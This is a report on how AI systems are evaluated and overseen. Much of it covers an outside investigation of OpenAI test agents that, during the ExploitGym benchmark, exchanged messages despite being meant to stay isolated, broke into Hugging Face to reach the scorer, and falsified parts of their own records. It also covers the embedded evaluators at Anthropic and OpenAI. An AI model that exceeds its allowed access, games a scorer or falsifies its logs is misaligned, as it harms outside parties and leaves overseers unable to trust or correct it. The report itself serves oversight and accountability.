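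The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators not to tune a test on the questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. This helps prevent inflated scores but makes the reported score less precise. An evaluator who kept 20% of a 300-question benchmark would have 60 questions left, and the standard error of a 50% score would rise from 2.9 percentage points to 6.5. A footnote allows smaller tuning sets when the benchmark is large.

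One recommendation is that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, in order to catch models that a provider is running in a degraded form. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it could weaken an evaluator's independence if followed carelessly. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the test until the result matches the developer's score will never discover that the score was misleading. Epoch's FrontierMath score for o3 was informative because it differed from OpenAI's.

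The document covers record-keeping in more depth than publication. The Canadian AI Safety Institute addressed publication in a companion piece, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding hazardous material such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. When time and computing power are short, the French institute advises evaluators to ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and to run light tests before thorough ones.

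The document leaves out how to interpret results, how to attack safeguards and how to measure a model's tendency to misbehave. It also does not settle whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. No one yet has a dependable way to tell whether a model has recognized a test if the model doesn't mention it. The network plans to work next on tests of agents, such as Zero Energy, which the document mostly leaves out.

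Written guidance also has no effect until evaluators apply it. The document recommends switching off internet access when a test doesn't need it. The UK institute announced the document on 23 July. Two days later, its agents began acting against real people over an internet connection the institute had left open.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

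Shared alerts could be valuable, since the UK institute's incident affected people who had no connection with the test. The promise of testing is weaker because its effect depends on who decides when testing is appropriate. If the developer decides, the Call adds little to the voluntary arrangement under which OpenAI let the UK institute begin testing GPT-6.2 Astra the next day.

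## An outside investigation after an incident: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must hack a piece of software through one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had already contacted the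 FBI by the time OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and agreed on 29 July to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes theirs as the only external investigation of the breach.

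### Seven questions and eighteen dates

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. It was a fair one, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs have no workable attack through the specified flaw, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. But it also shifts attention from the company that ran the test to the test itself. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the origin of the behaviour in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. The investigators therefore could not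 determine whether OpenAI should have prevented the agents' actions.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off that day, so the end date has some outside support. Checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI said that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

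Within these limits, the investigators saw more than most outside evaluators do. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought and let them question nine of its researchers. But they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. They also could not query the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers as well. That was a sensible precaution after the attack, but it ruled out the most informative experiments, such as running the model again with only solvable tasks to see whether it still misbehaved.

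In line with METR's policy, OpenAI paid no fee, but it provided computing credits, of which the investigators used about $400,000 worth. It also raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Nobody could keep the credits as income, but the investigation depended on them, so OpenAI controlled how much analysis the investigators could do.

### How two days became six

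OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They began with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected, asked for more, and received another 200. The full record of the agents' main message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data were.

OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August to clear up those questions but did not provide the broader data they had proposed, saying that this would take much longer. On that visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the collected transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and found that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then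 assembled roughly 1,200 transcripts using a simple text search, similar to one the investigators had suggested, and invited them back for 15 and 16 August.

The last visit changed the report considerably, because the investigators learned only then that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. A report published after the first visit would have missed this and relied on evidence selected by the company under investigation. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits. They also show the value of letting investigators publish the weaknesses of their evidence, because a company that has announced an independent investigation presumably doesn't want the investigators to report that the data were too thin.

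The investigators repeated their test on the final collection. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the collection included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. If the true share were only 95%, a sample of 100 would contain at most one untraceable message about 4% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037). The sample therefore supports a figure above 95%, but "well over" is less certain, because a result this good would occur about one time in five if the true share were 97%.

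This test can't detect messages that were missing from the board's record. OpenAI also supplied that record, which it estimated held at least 95% of the messages agents had exchanged through the same software store. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully. They also found some communication on outside services, which they believed was a small minority of the total.

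### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw model reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators made some changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

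The report opens with a "redaction summary statement", in which the investigators write that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Without such an assurance, when a company can delete passages without trace, readers can't tell whether it removed nothing or the main finding. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators say so, they would have had to change or drop the sentence, which would have warned readers without revealing what was removed. A financial auditor gives a similar signal by qualifying an opinion on a company's accounts.

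The statement is limited because the investigators judged what was important by their own conclusions on seven questions. A detail that had no bearing on those conclusions could still matter to Hugging Face or a regulator. The statement also covers only what OpenAI deleted, not evidence the company never showed the investigators or changes of tone they accepted. Some of the deletions noted in the text are substantial. One removed context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which anyone looking for the cause would examine first.

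Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about the pressure on their judgement. They explained in a footnote that METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. They didn't say which decisions were affected, so readers can't correct for any bias.

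The published findings suggest that OpenAI didn't use its power to hide embarrassing behaviour. According to the report, agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but they rarely held back. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

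### Too much to read

The three investigators spent 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises, where they had to make sense of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every transcript were that long, one reader would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. The messages and files would take more than 190 hours at ten seconds each.

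The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model. These agents often managed large teams of further agents. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators said that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. But the analysis was too long to read in full, so they read selected passages and checked what they could. They had time to absorb only a little of the final results on three of the twelve behaviours.

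Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues described three dangers in relying on it. It made mistakes, some of which they didn't catch for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Finally, Sol might have lied. The investigators didn't notice any lies, but they weren't confident that they would have.

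These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts returned by a plain text search, which anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers and the finding about motive both depend on Sol's reading of the transcripts. The finding about motive corrected earlier reports that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, Sol classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But when it listed every motive each agent had expressed, it found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or records in 89. The investigators thought the two motives were often hard to separate and had no time to check the classifications carefully, so the percentages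 are rough, although the correction is plausible.

The least certain findings come from searches that found almost nothing. The report says agents rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by humans. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they were not independent. The tool was also known to miss things. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, and a later search designed to find them missed several cases the investigators knew about. Much successful cheating would also be hard to find by its nature.

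A different model would have been a useful check on Sol's verdicts. OpenAI might well refuse to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor, but the investigators could have run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's own computers and compared its answers with Sol's. Two models can make the same mistakes, so people would still need to check a random sample by hand. If they checked 60 of Sol's verdicts and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 5%, because a model that was wrong 5% of the time would pass only about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). More time on the premises would have helped as much as better software, because each check could take hours. The investigators found that messages and snippets of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding context.

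Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis now, because they can't access the transcripts or the main model. The investigators did publish their methods in detail, including many of their search patterns. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis is the best outside check on the sequence of events, because it draws on records OpenAI never controlled. But it can't show how the agents reasoned or what they said to each other.

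### What METR had asked for

Shortly before the investigation began, METR had proposed a more thorough procedure for such incidents. According to The Decoder, companies would log every serious case of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. They would look for the motives behind the behaviour and the cause of those motives, such as particular training runs that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed that cause.

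METR acknowledged that a broader investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was of the narrower kind.

| What METR's proposal calls for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
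| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Removing parts of the training data to see their effect | Outside the agreed scope |

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". It was better than leaving OpenAI to investigate itself, and the company shared sensitive material while its own inquiry was still under way. Goyal and colleagues are more critical. They cite the three researchers, the six days, the agreed questions, the missing model and OpenAI's right to redact as evidence that nobody has settled what authority an outside auditor should have, even after a serious incident. Both assessments are reasonable, because OpenAI was generous for a voluntary arrangement, but it could have refused any of the investigators' requests, and another company could decline to invite anyone.

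In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an air crash without being invited. It has legal power to examine the wreckage and flight recorders, demand documents and compel testimony, and it decides which questions to pursue. The aircraft's manufacturer and the airline usually take part because they know the aircraft best. They may propose findings, but the board writes the report. The board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, although the Department of Transportation must formally respond to those it receives. The law also bars the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which separates the search for causes from the question of who should pay.

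An AI investigator with similar powers could have set its own dates and followed the agents into OpenAI's infrastructure. It could also have required the company to preserve the main model for testing under secure conditions. Its staff would have had less reason to soften a report to protect their future access, because no company could deny them that access. Even a public agency would still need AI to read so many records, along with enough time and staff to check the results.

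The comparison with aviation is also imperfect because the public may never hear about an agent that escapes from a test, whereas an airliner crash is hard to miss. A company that expects a compulsory investigation after every report has a reason not to look for such incidents or record them. METR also wants to avoid discouraging companies from disclosing misbehaviour. Companies would therefore need to be required to report incidents to an AI investigator, and those that report promptly might need some legal protection.

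### A reporting duty that did not apply

A California law, SB 53, already requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, but the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger that duty. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack injured nobody, and it began inside an evaluation. The exclusion of evaluations is particularly hard to defend after this case. Developers often switch off safeguards for evaluations, as OpenAI had done with Sol's cyber filters, so an agent that escapes from a test may be more dangerous than the same model in ordinary use.

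Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover the hack (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the order asks for recommendations on wider incident reporting and mandatory independent verification. The agencies' deadline was 16 November.

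### California's lawsuit

On the day of that deadline, California sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun investigating the company after the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the state doesn't need to show a breach of SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that, without proper oversight, it used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to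 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the wider pattern of incidents, all of which its agreement with the investigators had left out. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report examines one incident, and its readers had no way to know whether that incident was unusual.

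OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the steps OpenAI had taken since the attack included strengthening its safeguards and publishing detailed technical and independent reports. The outside investigation is evidence that OpenAI was willing to share information, but not that the new safeguards work, because the investigators had agreed not to assess them.

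A court can order a company to hand over evidence and can impose penalties, which METR can't do. But a lawsuit is slow, and a settlement could end it before the evidence becomes public. The state is trying to win its case, so its account is no more neutral than OpenAI's, and no judge has ruled on the allegations yet. So far, the California Attorney General complains, OpenAI has answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The three researchers OpenAI invited had received about 1,300 transcripts that the company said were unredacted. If the state's description is accurate, OpenAI gave far more evidence to investigators whose questions and publication it could limit than to the state, which could use that evidence against it in court.

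## Evaluators working inside the company: Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's, while the company is still training its models and using them internally. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack arrived at OpenAI after it was over and had six days on site, whereas an embedded evaluator would already have been there. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. The terms OpenAI agreed with its first one two months later are narrower than that promise.

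### What an evaluator can see from inside

Outsiders have usually tested a model when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Companies use new models internally long before they release them. During that time, a model with harmful aims could start a rogue deployment or corrupt the training of its successor. Whether it succeeds depends partly on company procedures that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also recognize a test and behave better than usual.

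Apollo had a commercial interest in saying this, since it charges for evaluations and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face case supports its argument. Most of the agents in that attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, so no test of a finished product could have caught them.

Evaluators who watch a model during training can learn things they couldn't learn from the finished model. Suppose a model starts cheating on programming tasks halfway through training and describes its tricks in its written reasoning. The company changes the training, and the tricks disappear from the reasoning. An evaluator who receives only the final version can't easily tell whether the company removed the cheating or taught the model not to mention it. The evaluator has a much better chance of finding out with snapshots of the model from before and after the change, a record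 of what the training rewarded, and a conversation with the engineer who made the change.

Embedded evaluators can also check a company's conduct. With access to Anthropic's records, for example, they could see whether the company had left unfavourable runs out of a system card.

### A promise and five conditions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Because nobody can rely on a company's promise to slow down without some way to check it, he proposed as the first step that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well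 as the finished models.

Amodei also admitted that publishing more was not enough. He noted that Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also said he supported the idea.

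Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted every leading developer to embed evaluators, on at least these conditions:

1. The evaluators are independent. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and offers no reward that depends on what they find.
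2. Each company takes in several organizations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. The evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
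4. The company can't retaliate over an unflattering conclusion. The evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits and can count on their funding even after a harsh report.
5. The evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data are an exception.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known computer scientists, and people from METR and the research laboratory Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as evaluators. Some signatories therefore stood to gain from the conditions. For instance, a ban on evaluators having other significant business with the company excludes large consulting firms that might compete with them. Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron, whose accounts it also audited, is still a good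 reason to have such a ban.

The third condition leaves the hardest question open. It allows a company to protect critical intellectual property without saying who decides what is critical.

### Anthropic hires its business partner

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty's work will include attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

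That comes to at least $200 million a year from each company. Anthropic's share alone would be about two and a half times the UK AI Security Institute's budget of roughly $80 million a year. The comparison is rough because the companies have described an expectation, not a binding commitment, and the money is for "building capacity", which could cover much more than evaluators' salaries.

Accenture already had a close commercial relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The arrangement therefore appears to fail the letter's first condition.

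Accenture's conflict of interest differs from that of Andersen, which wanted to keep Enron as a client. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales even if Anthropic accepted the criticism. Accenture has some reasons to be strict. Its clients would blame it if a model it had recommended caused serious damage, and Anthropic could not easily drop such a large customer over one bad report. But Accenture still gains if Claude is judged safe enough to sell, so its findings would not be independent verification.

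Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem, saying that money for evaluators should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it would pay Faculty directly because neither source existed yet. It said it chose Accenture because the firm's work with many industries gives it knowledge of how businesses use AI. It added that the evaluators would not reduce Anthropic's responsibility for its models but would make its accountability "more verifiable".

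The lack of a pooled fund explains why Anthropic is paying an evaluator, but not why it chose a business partner. Amodei's essay had named METR, which accepts no payment for its assessments, as an example of a suitable evaluator. Size may be part of the reason, because a nonprofit of METR's size would struggle to keep permanent teams inside several companies while continuing its other work, and Accenture can hire much faster. Anthropic could still have used a smaller evaluator first, or appointed a second one at the same time to check Faculty's conclusions.

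In September Anthropic said that many details of working with embedded evaluators were unsettled, and that no standards existed for what the evaluators should see or how they should report it. By November the company had begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI took longer to name its evaluators but chose four organizations with more experience in this kind of research. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced them on 16 November.

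| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Staff on site for six weeks |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
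| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will be able to question snapshots of the model from the training run, read records of what the model did and see what OpenAI's monitoring flagged. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring itself.

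These assignments cover the period before release, which earlier tests missed. Developers rely heavily on their own alignment tests, which outsiders have rarely been able to judge, and Transluce's assignment also fills that gap. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will report its views to both the company and the public.

Goodfire, which specializes in interpreting models' internal workings, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who plan to use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but helping OpenAI with its safety work is different from verifying that work.

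OpenAI will give the assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention what Altman had said in September.

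There is a case for starting small, because a company that opens its source code, training data and unreleased models to outsiders takes a security risk, and a six-week trial can expose problems before a larger team arrives. OpenAI calls this a first phase. The pilots will fall short of what was promised if later phases keep the same limits.

The public has seen the terms of these assessments but few, if any, findings so far. If work began when OpenAI made its announcement, Transluce's six weeks will end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027.

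### Who decides what the evaluators publish

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI had said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. Both were also seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, so a damaging report could have been expensive.

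Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, cites sources who said that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. With new firms, the company keeps the right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts, much as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

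Anthropic's exception for new firms conflicts with Amodei's promise. Anthropic could correct the mistakes a new firm may well make about a model by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply, without the power to block the report. New firms also have the least reputation to protect and the most reason to please Anthropic. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic can block reports from the evaluator with the closest business ties to it.

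OpenAI's position is better for readers, but its value to them still depends on what the company may call confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information that companies most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

In a hypothetical case, a company finds a way to train a model to write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering instead of 10,000, and the model answers just as well. This cuts the cost of the reasoning by 80%, and a competitor would like to copy the method. But the company's safety monitoring works by reading that reasoning, and it now has much less to read. An evaluator might conclude, mainly from the new training method, that the monitoring will miss more misbehaviour than the company claims. Publishing a description of the method would lose the company its advantage,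 but if the company deletes the description, readers can't assess the evaluator's warning.

Sometimes an evaluator could separate the two by reporting that the reasoning had become 80% shorter without explaining how. Competitors would still learn that such a reduction is possible, which is valuable to them. When the two can't be separated, someone has to decide whether the risk to the public outweighs the harm to the company, and the company is badly placed to judge that about its own secrets.

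Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, deal with part of this problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the deletions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

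The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it in another way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this if the logs confirm it. If the logs are missing, Apollo can report it only if OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

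OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and the company can be held to a formal statement. But conversations are most useful when they reveal something that isn't in the records and that the company would rather not confirm, and in those cases the rule lets OpenAI keep the information private.

The companies and evaluators also discussed two ways to prevent leaks, one of which was to have company employees observe the embedded teams as they worked. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a secret, but few employees would criticize their managers with an observer present. Observers would rule out the candid one-on-one conversations that the letter's signatories had asked for. Logging what evaluators open and copy would protect the company and interfere less with those conversations.

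The other measure would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, because an organization could send separate teams to different companies. If it applied to whole organizations, each would depend more on a single host and would find it harder to compare companies, as METR did when it examined four for its Frontier Risk Report.

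### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the new access produces useful results. In the Hugging Face investigation, a random check led to the discovery that the transcripts OpenAI had supplied left out most of the relevant activity. An evaluator who can see only what the company selects may reach a confident conclusion from an unrepresentative sample, even if they work in the company's offices.

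Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims that the developer makes and the evaluator tries to confirm or disprove. This is a sensible method, because a vague assurance that a company takes safety seriously can never be shown to be false. At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control.
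- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim shows how much evidence an evaluator may need. Suppose a company's agents have completed a million tasks, and the evaluators read 3,000 chosen at random and find no attempt at subversion. They can be 95% confident that fewer than one task in 1,000 involved an attempt, because if one in 1,000 did, a sample of 3,000 would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But one in 1,000 would still mean 1,000 attempts, and a single successful one could matter. The evaluators would have to read about 260,000 tasks, and again find no attempt, to show with the same confidence that there were fewer than ten.

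Searching for suspicious behaviour is more efficient than random sampling, but it misses behaviour the search can't recognize. Apollo's fourth claim is therefore important for its third. If OpenAI can't reliably detect the reasoning behind an attempt, a search of its records that finds nothing is weak evidence that no attempt took place. Apollo will receive "selected" models and training snapshots for the first stage of its work, so it will need to report who selected them and whether it could ask for others.

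Embedded work is also hard to repeat. Readers can't enter OpenAI's offices, and by the time a report appears the company may have retired the model or changed its procedures. It would help to have a second organization examine the same claim and to keep the records for later inspectors. OpenAI's first four evaluators have different subjects, so the public will learn about more aspects of the company but have little chance to compare independent answers to the same question.

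Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the evaluators' findings little weight when making decisions. The letter's signatories wanted evaluators to be able to communicate directly with the board, which would at least make it difficult for directors to say they had not been told about the findings.

### What happened to resident inspectors

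Governments have put inspectors inside companies for decades. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the idea to nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at plants. The commission employs these inspectors, so a plant's owner can't choose them, dismiss them or edit their reports. It also limits them to seven years at one plant, to keep them from getting too close to the people they inspect.

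On-site inspectors have sometimes failed to recognize serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stationed inspectors at the plant for years, and they had known about signs of a leak but had not recognized how serious it was.

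After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to review its bank supervision. Beim reported in 2009 that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks and warned of regulatory capture, in which officials come to share the outlook of the firms they oversee. This can happen even to honest inspectors, because those who spend every day with a company's staff rely on them for explanations, get to like them and begin to find their assumptions natural.

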